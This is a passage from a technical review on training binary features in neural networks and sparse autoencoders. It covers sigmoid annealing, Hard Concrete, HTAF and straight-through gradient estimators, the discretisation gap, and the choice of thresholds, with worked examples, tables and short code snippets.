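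A schedule can also go from a chosen start to a chosen end over $N$ steps:

$$\tau_n = \tau_0\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{end}}}{\tau_0}\right)^{n/N}.$$

If the temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, for example, it is 0.1 at the halfway point. *BCJR-QAT* (2026) uses this formula to compress a network's weights to a few bits each, and picks an end temperature at which the soft values differ from the hard ones by at most a few percent of their range. The starting temperature is harder to choose. In the decision trees, setting it higher than necessary lowered the final accuracy.

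Image retrieval researchers anneal the relaxation by increasing its slope. *HashNet* (2017) learns codes made of −1 and +1, which let a search engine compare images quickly. It replaces the sign function with $\tanh(\beta x)$ and repeatedly trains the network, raises $\beta$, and resumes from the current weights, a method it calls learning by continuation. Since $\tanh(\beta x) = 2\sigma(2\beta x) - 1$, this is the sigmoid relaxation with $\tau = 1/(2\beta)$ and outputs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. *Deep Attention-guided Hashing* (2018) uses the same increasing sequence of slopes and argues that training this way leaves no extra error from a separate rounding step. This is true only in the limit of infinite $\beta$, because at any finite $\beta$, inputs close enough to zero still get intermediate codes.

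Initialization also matters. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) anneals the entries of small truth tables in all layers at once. These entries have to be 0 or 1 in the finished network. The underlying real numbers are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and the slope starts small, so every entry begins near the steepest part of its sigmoid. Binary features can't all stay near that part for long. If a feature is present on 0.1% of tokens, nearly all its pre-activations have to end up below the threshold, where later gradients are weak.

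### Annealing compared with hard bits during training

The alternative to gradually sharpening a sigmoid is to use hard bits from the start and estimate the gradient with the straight-through estimator. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) treats these as the two main families of approximation. Annealing the sigmoid keeps the forward and backward passes consistent, but the network uses hard bits only at the end of training, if at all.

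Jang and colleagues got a lower loss with the relaxation than with the plain straight-through estimator. For a generative model of handwritten digits with 200 binary units, the loss measured with hard bits was 105.0 with the annealed relaxation and 116.0 with the straight-through estimator. On half-digits, with the temperature fixed, the difference was small (58.5 with the relaxation and 58.9 without).

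Krutský, Šír and colleagues (2025), in *Binarizing Physics-Inspired GNNs for Combinatorial Optimization*, found that the answer can flip with the problem. They trained graph neural networks, whose units correspond to the nodes of a graph and exchange information along its edges, to give every node a 0 or a 1. In the maximum-cut problem the aim is to have as many edges as possible between nodes with different values. The original method trains with an ordinary sigmoid and rounds at the end. Krutský and colleagues compared it with three annealed versions, in which $1/\tau$ starts at 1 and rises linearly, logarithmically or exponentially over the epochs, and with the straight-through estimator. Each graph had 1,000 nodes. The numbers are edges cut, for the best of five training runs, averaged over 20 graphs:

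| Edges per node | Plain sigmoid | Best annealed sigmoid | Straight-through | Half of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,274 | 1,283 | 1,062 | 750 |
| 5 | 1,862 | 1,888 | 1,469 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 3,144 | 3,165 | 2,089 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 3,987 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 9,700 | 12,500 |

On sparse graphs, annealing was slightly better than the plain sigmoid and much better than the straight-through estimator. On dense graphs, every sigmoid version gave all nodes a 0, which cuts no edges. The loss penalises neighbours that are both 1, and in a dense graph these penalties push all outputs towards 0 early in training. Some outputs later rise again on sparse graphs, but not on dense ones. Once the sigmoid has saturated, lowering the temperature only flattens it further. With hard bits, the pre-activations stayed near zero, where they could still change.

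On graphs with 10 or more edges per node, the straight-through estimator cut fewer edges than tossing a coin for each node would on average (last column), although Krutský and colleagues count the dense graphs as a success for hard bits. It also did worse than a simple method on their other problem, finding a large set of nodes with no edges between them. On graphs with 50 edges per node it found 8 nodes, whereas adding permitted nodes until none are left gives at least 20. So hard bits prevented the collapse without producing good solutions. Changing the loss also prevented the collapse. With a version that imposes no penalty until two neighbours' soft values sum to more than 1, the plain sigmoid cut 4,123 edges at 20 edges per node and 8,482 at 50.

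A sparse dictionary could have the same problem, because its training also pushes most features towards 0 on most inputs. If a feature's pre-activations all fall far below the threshold before the temperature drops, annealing will not turn the feature back on.

### Hard Concrete: exact zeros and ones during training

However low the temperature, a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. For a single feature this hardly matters, but in a dictionary of 16,384 features, soft values of 0.001 on all the absent ones add up to the weight of about 16 present ones. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solve this with the Hard Concrete distribution. They stretch and clip a binary Concrete sample $s$, with the same numbers as in Kaiser and Bengio's stretched sigmoid:

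$$z = \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big).$$

Every sample with $s \le 1/12$ becomes an exact 0, and every sample with $s \ge 11/12$ an exact 1. Solving for the noise gives the probabilities

$$P(z=0) = \sigma(-a - \tau\ln 11), \qquad P(z=1) = \sigma(a - \tau\ln 11).$$

At $\tau = 2/3$, a logit of 0.3 gives an exact 0 in 13% of draws, an exact 1 in 21%, and something in between in 66%. At a logit of −3, 80% of draws are exact zeros and 19% fall in between. Clipped samples pass no gradient back, since a small change in the logit leaves them at 0 or 1, so only the draws in between train the encoder.

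The formula also gives the probability that a feature is not exactly zero, $\sigma(a + \tau\ln 11)$, as a smooth function of the logit. Adding these probabilities over all features gives the expected number of active features, which a training loss can penalise directly. Louizos and colleagues used this penalty to delete weights and units from a network, so their gates are the same for all inputs. The mathematics also allows an encoder to compute separate logits for each input.

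Hard Concrete doesn't guarantee binary values after training. At that point, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and apply the stretch and the clip to $\sigma(a)$, which gives 0.59 for a logit of 0.3. A presence indicator therefore still needs a threshold. Because the stretch is symmetric around one half, a threshold there gives the same bit with or without the stretch and the clip.

### A steep sigmoid with heavier tails

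If the trouble with a steep sigmoid is that its gradient vanishes away from the threshold, one can look for a function that is equally steep at zero but flattens more slowly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, propose the Heavy-Tailed Activation Function (HTAF),

$$\mathrm{HTAF}(x) = \sigma\big(\alpha_1 \tanh(\alpha_0 x)\big),$$

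with two positive constants. The network trains with this function and afterwards runs with the step function at zero in its place.

The slope of HTAF at zero is $\alpha_0\alpha_1/4$, the same as for a plain sigmoid with $\tau = 1/(\alpha_0\alpha_1)$. Far from zero, the sigmoid's slope shrinks like $e^{-\alpha_0\alpha_1|x|}$, while HTAF's shrinks like $e^{-2\alpha_0|x|}$. The tanh levels off at $\pm 1$, so the outer sigmoid's input never exceeds $\alpha_1$ in magnitude, which limits how much the sigmoid can saturate. The remaining decay comes from the tanh, and a small $\alpha_0$ makes it slow. With $\alpha_0 = 1.5$ and $\alpha_1 = 5$, HTAF's slope at $x = 2$ is about 0.0005, some 220 times that of the matching sigmoid, and at $x = 3$ it is about 19,000 times that of the sigmoid. Both slopes still decay exponentially, so HTAF's tails are heavy only relative to the sigmoid's.

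Park and colleagues also prove how closely HTAF follows the step. Choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ below one half and let $L = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. If

$$\alpha_1 > L \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_0 \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{\alpha_1+L}{\alpha_1-L},$$

then HTAF differs from the step by at most $\epsilon$ for all inputs at least $\epsilon$ away from zero. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha_1 = 5$ this requires $\alpha_0 \ge 4.72$. As $\alpha_1$ grows, the required product $\alpha_0\alpha_1$ approaches $L/\epsilon \approx 22$. A plain sigmoid with a slope of 22 meets the same tolerance, so the bound gives HTAF no advantage in accuracy of approximation, and its case rests on the tails. The bound doesn't cover inputs inside the window either. To extend it to a network with one hidden layer, Park and colleagues assume that pre-activations rarely fall there, and even then the permitted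 error grows with the number of units.

They tested HTAF on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with three kinds of network. Spiking networks pass on pulses over several time steps, binary networks restrict both weights and activations to two values, and threshold-unit networks are ordinary ones with step functions as activations. All accuracies are averages over five runs, measured with hard steps:

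| Network | Dataset | HTAF | Straight-through | Steep sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Spiking | CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 63.9% | 66.2% |
| Binary | CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 75.3% | 60.6% |
| Binary | CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 45.2% | 31.3% |
| Threshold-unit | CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 83.3% | 74.5% |
| Threshold-unit | CIFAR-100 | 57.6% | 56.7% | 45.6% |

The largest gain over the straight-through estimator is 5.3 points, for threshold units on CIFAR-10. In four of the other five rows the two are within a point of each other, and Park and colleagues report no error bars for these datasets, so it is hard to tell whether those differences are real. The steep sigmoid is a weak baseline because its temperature was fixed throughout training at one of four values between 0.01 and 0.1, a poor choice given the gradient arithmetic. They didn't include an annealed sigmoid,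 which might have done much better.

HTAF also did no better than the steep sigmoid on two of four tabular datasets, one on customers who cancel a phone contract and one on credit applicants. An ordinary network with continuous activations beat HTAF on all four. Another way to get a spiking network is to train a continuous network and convert it afterwards. Converted networks that ran for 200 time steps were more accurate than HTAF on both CIFAR datasets (92.1% and 68.9%), but inference took roughly 60 times as long.

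Depth also limits training, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers. Park and colleagues tracked the first layer's gradient in networks without batch normalisation, a common technique for keeping pre-activations in a moderate range. The steep sigmoid's gradient vanished at every depth they tried. HTAF's gradient did not vanish with three or four hidden layers, but it did with five, and lowering $\alpha_0$ at that depth didn't reliably help. They also replaced the activations in the last few layers of 32-layer language models, then in progressively more layers, and fine-tuned the models. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell as they replaced more layers, though less with HTAF than with the straight-through estimator.

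One also cannot lower $\alpha_0$ indefinitely. To preserve the slope at an input of zero, $\alpha_1$ has to rise in proportion, and the gradient in the tails contains a factor of about $e^{-\alpha_1}$. For $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_1 = 220$, one of the pairs that Park and colleagues include in their search, this factor is around $10^{-96}$, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Moderate pairs avoid this, but the two constants still need tuning, as the temperature does. A layer of binary features needs only one such function between encoder and decoder, so the depth problem matters less there. Park and colleagues use HTAF in this way for image classifiers with binary concepts.

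## Thresholding on the forward pass with a substitute gradient

The straight-through estimator gives the decoder hard bits from the first training step, so the decoder can't learn to depend on intermediate values. Only the backward pass uses a smooth function, whose slope replaces the zero slope of the step. Bengio and colleagues named the method and attribute the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace it back further, to the perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s whose learning rule treats the hard threshold as if its output equalled its input.

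### Hard bits forward, a smooth slope backward

Let $z = H_0(a)$ be the bit and $L$ the loss. Backpropagation computes $\partial L/\partial z$ in the usual way, because everything after the bit is smooth. The chain rule would then multiply by the slope of the step, which is zero. The straight-through estimator multiplies by a substitute slope $g(a)$ instead:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} := \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot g(a).$$

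The common substitutes treat pre-activations differently:

| Substitute function | $g(-3)$ | $g(-0.2)$ | $g(0.2)$ | $g(3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped identity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.045 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.045 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU clipped at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the backward pass treats the threshold as the identity, a feature far on the wrong side of the threshold gets the full gradient, but pre-activations can drift without limit. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses a clipped identity for activations of 0 and 1, which stops the drift by setting the gradient to zero when a pre-activation is more than 1 away from the threshold. A feature with a pre-activation of −3 then stays there unless other inputs change the shared weights.

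Bengio and colleagues found that the identity worked better than the sigmoid as the source of the substitute gradient for sparse gates in a handwritten digit classifier. With the identity, the test error was 1.39%, compared with 1.60% for ordinary ReLU gates, a difference of about 21 images in a test set of 10,000.

In code, with a decoder weight `d` and a target `y`, the deterministic version is:

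```
# forward
z = 1 if a >= 0 else 0
loss = (y - d*z)**2

# backward
grad_z = 2*(d*z - y)*d
grad_d = 2*(d*z - y)*z
grad_a = grad_z * g(a)
```

The Gumbel version adds logistic noise, thresholds the noisy sum, and takes the gradient from the relaxed sample:

```
u = uniform(0, 1)
x = a + log(u / (1 - u))
s = sigmoid(x / tau)            # relaxed sample
h = 1 if x >= 0 else 0          # hard sample
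z = s + stop_gradient(h - s)
```

The function `stop_gradient` returns its argument unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The last line therefore gives $z$ the value of $h$ on the forward pass and the slope of $s$ when automatic differentiation computes the gradient.

### One update by hand

Take $a = -0.2$, $d = 2$, $y = 1.8$, the identity as substitute and a learning rate of 0.05. For simplicity, let $a$ itself be the trainable number. The bit is 0, so the loss is $1.8^2 = 3.24$. The decoder weight gets no gradient because the bit multiplying it is 0. The gradient for the bit is $2(0-1.8)\cdot 2 = -7.2$. The identity passes this to $a$ unchanged, so $a$ rises by 0.36 to 0.16. The bit is now 1 and the loss falls to 0.04.

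With the sigmoid's slope, $a$ would have needed three updates to cross zero, and the loss would have stayed at 3.24 until the third. A gradient of −7.2 normally means that a small increase in $a$ lowers the loss slightly, but here the loss doesn't change until $a$ crosses zero.

The first update went the right way, but the next ones don't:

| Update | $a$ before | Bit | Loss | Gradient for $a$ | $a$ after | $d$ after |
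|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.200 | 0 | 3.24 | −7.2 | 0.160 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 1.980 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.5 | −0.001 | 1.918 |
| 7 | −0.001 | 0 | 3.24 | −6.9 | 0.344 | 1.918 |

If $z$ could be any real number, the loss $(1.8-2z)^2$ would be smallest at $z = 0.9$. So when the bit is 1, the gradient pushes it down towards 0.9, even though the only lower value it can take is 0. After six updates the bit switches off and the loss jumps back to 3.24. By the time the bit switches back on, the decoder weight is close enough to 1.8 that $a$ stays positive and settles at about 0.12.

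If the decoder weight is much too large, even the first update is wrong. With $d = 5$ and $y = 1$, the substitute gradient at $a=-0.2$ is −10, so gradient descent raises $a$ to 0.3 and switches the feature on. The feature should have stayed off, because the loss is 1 for every negative $a$ and 16 for every positive one.

Both errors have the same cause. Let $r$ be the part of the target that the other features leave unexplained and $d$ the feature's direction. The best real-valued strength for the feature is then

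$$t = \frac{d\cdot r}{\|d\|^2}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(1) - L(0) = \|d\|^2(1-2t).$$

The better bit is 1 if $t$ exceeds one half and 0 otherwise, but the gradient at the current bit always points towards $t$. If $t$ is above 1 or below 0, this is the right direction from either value. If $t$ lies between 0 and 1, as in the two examples (0.9 and 0.2), the gradient pushes the bit away from its current value, even when that value is the better one.

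Bengio and colleagues write that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer, though not necessarily through several. The example with $t=0.2$ shows that even a single layer needs a further condition, such as a loss that only rises or only falls between 0 and 1. In a sparse autoencoder, sign errors probably become more common as training proceeds. At first the unexplained part of the input is large compared with any one feature, so $t$ often lies outside the interval from 0 to 1. Once the reconstruction is good, the unexplained part is about the size of a single feature or less, so $t$ falls inside the interval more often.

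### Bias and variance with random bits

With noise, one can compare the substitute gradient with a true one, because the average loss changes smoothly with the probability $p = \sigma(a)$ of a 1. Let $f(z)$ be the loss as a function of one bit, with everything else fixed. Shekhovtsov (2021), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators*, compares

$$\underbrace{f(1)-f(0)}_{\text{true slope in } p} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \underbrace{(1-p)\,f'(0) + p\,f'(1)}_{\text{average straight-through slope}} .$$

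The variance of the straight-through slope is $p(1-p)\,(f'(1)-f'(0))^2$. If $f$ is a straight line, the bias and the variance are both zero. Shekhovtsov cites evidence that typical networks come closer to this case as their layers get wider, at least early in training.

In the first example the true slope is $0.04 - 3.24 = -3.2$, and the average straight-through slope is $-7.2 + 8p$. They are equal at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$ the straight-through slope is −7.12, more than twice as steep as the true slope, and at $p = 0.99$ it is +0.72, which has the wrong sign. The straight-through slope is zero at $p = 0.9$, so the encoder stops there, although a bit that is always 1 would give a lower loss.

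To see what is missing, split the average squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-dz)^2\big] = (y-dp)^2 + d^2\,p(1-p).$$

The average straight-through slope is exactly the derivative of the first part. It omits the derivative of the second part, the penalty on uncertain bits, so it lacks the pressure towards clear-cut logits that the noise was supposed to create. The same holds for any number of independent bits with a linear decoder and squared error. The decoder receives hard bits, so it gets the full gradient, and in this example it can solve the problem by moving $d$ to 1.8. But with many inputs, all the inputs share one decoder direction, and $t$ will be between 0 and 1 for some of them.

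The Gumbel version can restore the missing penalty, but Shekhovtsov proves that as the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, its variance grows in proportion to $1/\tau$ while its bias vanishes for quadratic losses. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* describes it as usually balancing bias and variance better than training on relaxed values alone. That paper also derives a version with lower variance and the same bias by averaging analytically over part of the noise.

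Another remedy uses the slopes at both ends. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) shows that the straight-through estimator is a first-order approximation of the true gradient and proposes ReinMax, a second-order approximation that needs no second derivatives. For a quadratic loss, the average of the two slopes is exact: $(-7.2+0.8)/2 = -3.2$.

A single sample is enough to estimate this average. The gradient estimate for $a$ is the slope multiplied by $(1-p)/2$ when the bit is 1 and by $p/2$ when it is 0. In Shekhovtsov's test on a generative model of digits, this estimator, known as DARN, accumulated much less bias than the plain one, but it diverged at larger learning rates and overfitted significantly. In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, Hooper and Shekhovtsov study all estimators of this type that are exact for linear losses. They prove that ReinMax is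 identical to a method called ZGR and derive new estimators with the lowest variance, which they report are at least competitive with every existing one.

It can be hard to tell which estimator a program uses. Shekhovtsov examined BayesBiNN, a method for training binary weights that supposedly used the Gumbel relaxation at a temperature of $10^{-10}$. The gradients should have been far too noisy to learn from, but the method got good results. The published code contained a small constant, also $10^{-10}$, that in effect turned the estimator into the deterministic straight-through one. That estimator has no variance but more bias than the random version.

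Unbiased estimators also exist. The oldest, REINFORCE, uses $(z-\sigma(a))(L-b)$ as the gradient for $a$, where the baseline $b$ is any constant. In the first example at $a=0$ and with $b=0$, this gives 0.02 when the bit is 1 and −1.62 when it is 0. The average is −0.8, the correct value, and a baseline of 1.64 makes both draws exactly −0.8. But with thousands of random bits, $L$ also varies with all the other bits, and no constant can remove that variation. Bengio and colleagues needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates they trained this way. REBAR reduces the variance with a correction computed from the Concrete relaxation, and ARM compares the losses of two passes with paired noise. According to Shekhovtsov, REINFORCE with baselines is still too noisy for deep layers, and the computation needed by the other methods grows with the square of the number of random layers. *Path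 Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) therefore argues for accepting a small bias in return for much less variance. These objections are weaker for a dictionary, which has only one binary layer, though extra passes still take time.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Without noise, the true gradient of the loss on any single input is zero almost everywhere, but averaging the loss over a continuous distribution of inputs makes it smooth. Yin and colleagues use this to study a two-layer network with binary activations and Gaussian inputs, whose targets come from another network of the same form. They call the substitute gradient a coarse gradient and note that it is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't apply.

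They prove that with ReLU or clipped ReLU as the substitute, the average coarse gradient correlates positively with the true one. With a small enough learning rate, the loss then falls at every step, and training converges to a local minimum or a saddle point. With the identity, the coarse gradient may not vanish near certain poor local minima, and training becomes unstable there. In experiments on small photographs, with activations of 2 or 4 bits, training with the identity or the plain ReLU was also unstable at good minima, and moved away from them to higher loss and lower accuracy. Clipped ReLU worked best in the deeper networks.

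This result doesn't transfer easily to sparse features. Under Gaussian inputs each unit is active half the time, so a substitute that passes gradients only for active units still passes them often. A feature for Arabic script should be active on perhaps one token in a thousand. With either ReLU substitute, an Arabic token on which the feature is wrongly off contributes no gradient to the feature's encoder weights.

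The identity has guarantees of its own in narrower settings. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, considers a classifier with binary activations, labels $y = \pm1$ and weights that start at zero. In one regime, where the output is saturated, training with the identity is exactly subgradient descent (gradient descent for functions with kinks) on

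$$\max(0,\, -y\,u^{\top}x),$$

where the vector $u$ represents the first layer's weights. This function is convex and measures how far the real-valued $u^\top x$ lies on the wrong side of zero. The procedure thus minimises a genuine loss, but one that depends on the pre-activation instead of the bit. Ying shows that after $n^2$ steps on $n$ examples, the excess error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Training with a substitute gradient may reach the best solution and then leave it, so the last checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) analyses networks whose weights are also binary and finds that, when labels are noisy, training repeatedly hits the optimal weights exactly and then moves away. The bit in the worked example behaved similarly, even without noise. For $n$-dimensional inputs, the paper shows that about $n^2$ samples are enough for the average over training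 steps to converge, while the guarantee for the last step requires about $n^4$.

### The discretisation gap

A hard forward pass removes the discretisation gap, the drop in performance from rounding soft values, because training already computes the loss from hard values. If training used Gumbel noise, switching it off afterwards can still change the bits. Hard bits don't guarantee good solutions either, and the straight-through estimator gave weak results on graph problems. Park and colleagues attribute such failures to the mismatch between the forward and backward passes, which their heavy-tailed function avoids.

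Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap in logic gate networks. Each neuron takes two inputs from the previous layer and applies one of the 16 possible logic gates for two bits, such as AND or OR. In standard training, each neuron has 16 logits, turns them into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of all 16 gates. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest logit. The version with Gumbel noise applies only the gate with the largest noisy logit on each forward pass and uses the softmax only for gradients.

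On CIFAR-10, with 12 layers of 256,000 neurons, the Gumbel version reached the standard network's best accuracy 4.5 times faster in wall-clock time and reduced the gap by 98%. The choice of gate was still about as uncertain as at initialisation for 49.8% of the neurons in the standard network and for none in the Gumbel version.

The gap that shrank by 98% was fairly small to begin with. In standard networks with six layers, the final gap was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on handwritten digits, although deeper networks had larger gaps that took longer to close. Yousefi and colleagues also trained a version with noise but without the straight-through estimator. This version converged faster than the standard network and had a smaller gap. Adding the straight-through estimator reduced the gap further but slowed convergence slightly, so the speed-up seems to come from the noise. The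 temperature mostly affected training speed. Values from 0.05 to 1 all gave a maximum accuracy of about 57%, but training took twice as long at 1 as at 0.25.

Yousefi and colleagues explain the effect of the noise by curvature. Let $f$ be the loss as a function of the 16 logits $v$ of one neuron after division by the temperature. Adding Gumbel noise $G$ and expanding to second order gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f\Big(v + \frac{G}{\tau}\Big)\Big] = f(v) + \frac{\pi^2}{12\tau^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_f(v) + O(\tau^{-3}),$$

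where $\mathrm{tr}\,H_f$, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ in the 16 directions. The noise's mean drops out, because a softmax doesn't change when all its inputs shift equally. Its variance of $\pi^2/6$ produces the second term. Minimising the average loss therefore also penalises curvature and favours flat regions, where replacing soft choices by hard ones should do less damage.

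The argument is suggestive at best. The formula describes a network with soft values on the forward pass, while the proposed method uses hard ones. The formula also omits terms that are small only at high temperatures, yet the paper uses it to explain behaviour at temperatures that go below 0.1. The measured trace fell with the temperature, as predicted, but it was negative, and a negative trace does not by itself indicate a flat surface.

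The mathematics applies to feature activations more directly than the experiments do. A single bit with logistic noise has the same expansion, with $\frac{\pi^2}{6\tau^2}f''$ as the second term. But in the experiments, which use logic gate networks, the noise selects among 16 gates per neuron, and the logits are free parameters that apply to every input. An encoder computes a new logit for each input from shared weights, so it can't settle each choice separately. *Mind the Gap* doesn't test whether Gumbel noise would speed up training or shrink the gap for binary features, so either benefit is an inference.

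The main ways to train a binary feature differ as follows:

| Method | Values forward | Gradient backward | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed only | Soft values at a fixed temperature | Exact slope of the relaxed network | The decoder relies on intermediate values that rounding destroys |
| Annealed | Soft values that approach 0 and 1 | Exact slope, increasingly limited to inputs near the threshold | Features freeze on the wrong side as the sigmoid sharpens |
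| Straight-through | Hard bits | Slope of the identity, a clipped function or a sigmoid | Bits flip back and forth, or switch on when that raises the loss |
| Gumbel straight-through | Hard random bits | Slope of the relaxed sample | Noisy gradients at low temperatures, and different bits once the noise is off |

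## Choosing the threshold

The training methods described so far fix the threshold at zero and train the encoder to move pre-activations to the correct side. Binarising an existing feature, or measuring how well it tracks Arabic script, requires choosing a threshold. The threshold determines how often the feature fires, how many of its firings are correct, and how much of the original activation the binary value can reproduce.

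### What the common rules hold constant

| Rule | What it holds constant | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on the pre-activation, with a learned bias | Nothing directly; training moves the cut to improve reconstruction | Firing frequency and precision |
| Probability of one half | A minimum precision of 50%, if the probabilities are accurate | Firing frequency |
| TopK | The number of features kept per input | The cut itself, from one input to the next |
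| Top quantile per unit | Each unit's firing frequency | Precision and reconstruction |
| Fraction of the observed range | The cut's position relative to the largest activation | All three |
| Fixed cut on pooled activations | The total strength needed for a 1 | All three, depending on the text's length |

A learned bias can offset any threshold, so gradient descent sets the effective threshold along with the other weights. Thresholding the sigmoid's output at probability $p$ is the same as thresholding the logit at $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for $p = 0.5$ and −2.2 for Salakhutdinov and Hinton's $p = 0.1$. *InterpretCC* tunes $p$. If the network learned accurate probabilities from labels, a feature that fires at a threshold of 0.5 is at least 50% likely to be correct, but the sigmoid's output has no such meaning when the network is trained without labels.

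With TopK, the threshold is the $k$-th largest pre-activation. In the first section's example, with $k=2$ and pre-activations of 2.1, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, the third feature is on. If the fourth pre-activation rises to 1.5, the third feature switches off, although its own pre-activation hasn't changed. Quirke and colleagues apply TopK and then turn every positive value into a 1, so their bits also depend on the other features. Across a dictionary of 16,384 features with $k=32$, the average firing frequency is at most 0.2%, but a single feature can fire far more or less often.

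Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave each unit its own cut. They compared units of image networks with labels for objects, materials, colours and other concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For unit $k$ they chose the cut $T_k$ so that

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

over all positions in all images. This makes units with very different scales comparable, since each fires on 0.5% of positions. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. A unit counted as a detector if its best IoU exceeded 0.04.

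The fixed firing frequency limits which concepts a unit can match. If the unit fires on 0.5% of the scored pixels and the concept covers a larger share $q$, the IoU can't exceed $0.005/q$. With an IoU threshold of 0.04, a unit that responded perfectly to blue would therefore fail the test if more than 12.5% of the pixels were blue. Bau and colleagues report that their qualitative results are insensitive to the IoU threshold, but that claim doesn't cover the activation quantile. The quantile also doesn't suit very sparse features, because a feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens has too few positive activations to fill the top 0.5%.

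A threshold set at a fraction of the observed range depends on the most extreme activation. If activations range from 0 to 10, a threshold at 20% of the range is 2, but a single activation of 20 would raise it to 4. The work on weight-sparse transformers searches for a suitable fraction instead of fixing it in advance.

When activations are summed over a text, longer texts can pass a fixed threshold more easily. Quirke and colleagues describe a text-classification method that sums each feature's activations over the tokens and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1. A feature with an activation of 0.05 on every token would exceed this threshold in any text longer than 20 tokens. Averaging removes this dependence on length but weakens isolated signals, so a single activation of 10 in a text of 100 tokens averages only 0.1.

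A fixed threshold on individual activations is also sensitive to their scale. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) counts interpretable features using only activations above 15. The paper describes this threshold as a trade-off between the number of features and their quality, and acknowledges that one of the compared architectures probably needs a lower one. A count at 15 may therefore understate how many good features that architecture has.

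### The best cut for reconstruction

Take one isolated feature, so that no other feature can compensate for its errors. We want to replace its strength $s$ with one of two levels, 0 for absent and $r$ for present. (The numbers in this example are arithmetic, not measurements.) The squared error is $s^2$ if we output 0 and $(s-r)^2$ if we output $r$. The second is smaller when

$$s^2 > (s-r)^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac r2 .$$

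The best cut therefore lies midway between the two levels. This is the earlier condition $t > \tfrac12$ for the better bit, with the strength measured in units of $r$. For a given cut $\theta$, the best level is the mean of the strengths above it. The optimum has to satisfy both conditions:

$$\theta = \frac r2, \qquad r = \mathbb{E}[s \mid s \ge \theta].$$

Suppose the feature's strength, when it is active, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then a fraction $e^{-\theta}$ of the firings exceed $\theta$, and the mean strength of those firings is $\theta + 1$. Setting $r = \theta + 1$ and $\theta = r/2$ gives $\theta = 1$ and $r = 2$.

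To get the loss, note that the average squared strength is 2. Outputting $r$ instead of 0 changes the error by $2rs - r^2$ in our favour, which averages $r^2$ over the firings kept. The share of the squared size that the two-level version loses is

$$1 - \frac{e^{-\theta}(1+\theta)^2}{2}.$$

| Cut | Best upper level | Firings kept | Squared size lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 61% | 32% |
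| 1 | 2 | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 3 | 14% | 39% |
| 3 | 4 | 5% | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 nearly halves the loss, even though it discards 63% of the firings. Most of the discarded firings were weak and contributed little to the total.

For a cut at zero there is a formula for any distribution. All firings stay, so the best level is their mean $\mu$ and the remaining error is their variance $\sigma^2$. The share lost is the variance over the mean square,

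$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

For the exponential distribution, this is one half. If the strengths cluster around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is only 4%, because the feature was already nearly binary.

In a real dictionary, features overlap and can partly offset each other's errors, so these percentages don't carry over directly. Training with binary features would also change the distribution of strengths, which this example holds fixed.

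### How JumpReLU autoencoders learn their thresholds

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave every feature of a sparse autoencoder its own trainable threshold. Their activation function is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H_\theta(z).$$

JumpReLU returns 0 below the threshold and leaves the pre-activation unchanged above it. With a threshold of 1, a pre-activation of 0.9 becomes 0 and one of 3 stays 3. Autoencoders that use JumpReLU therefore don't have binary features, because a feature can take any value above the threshold.

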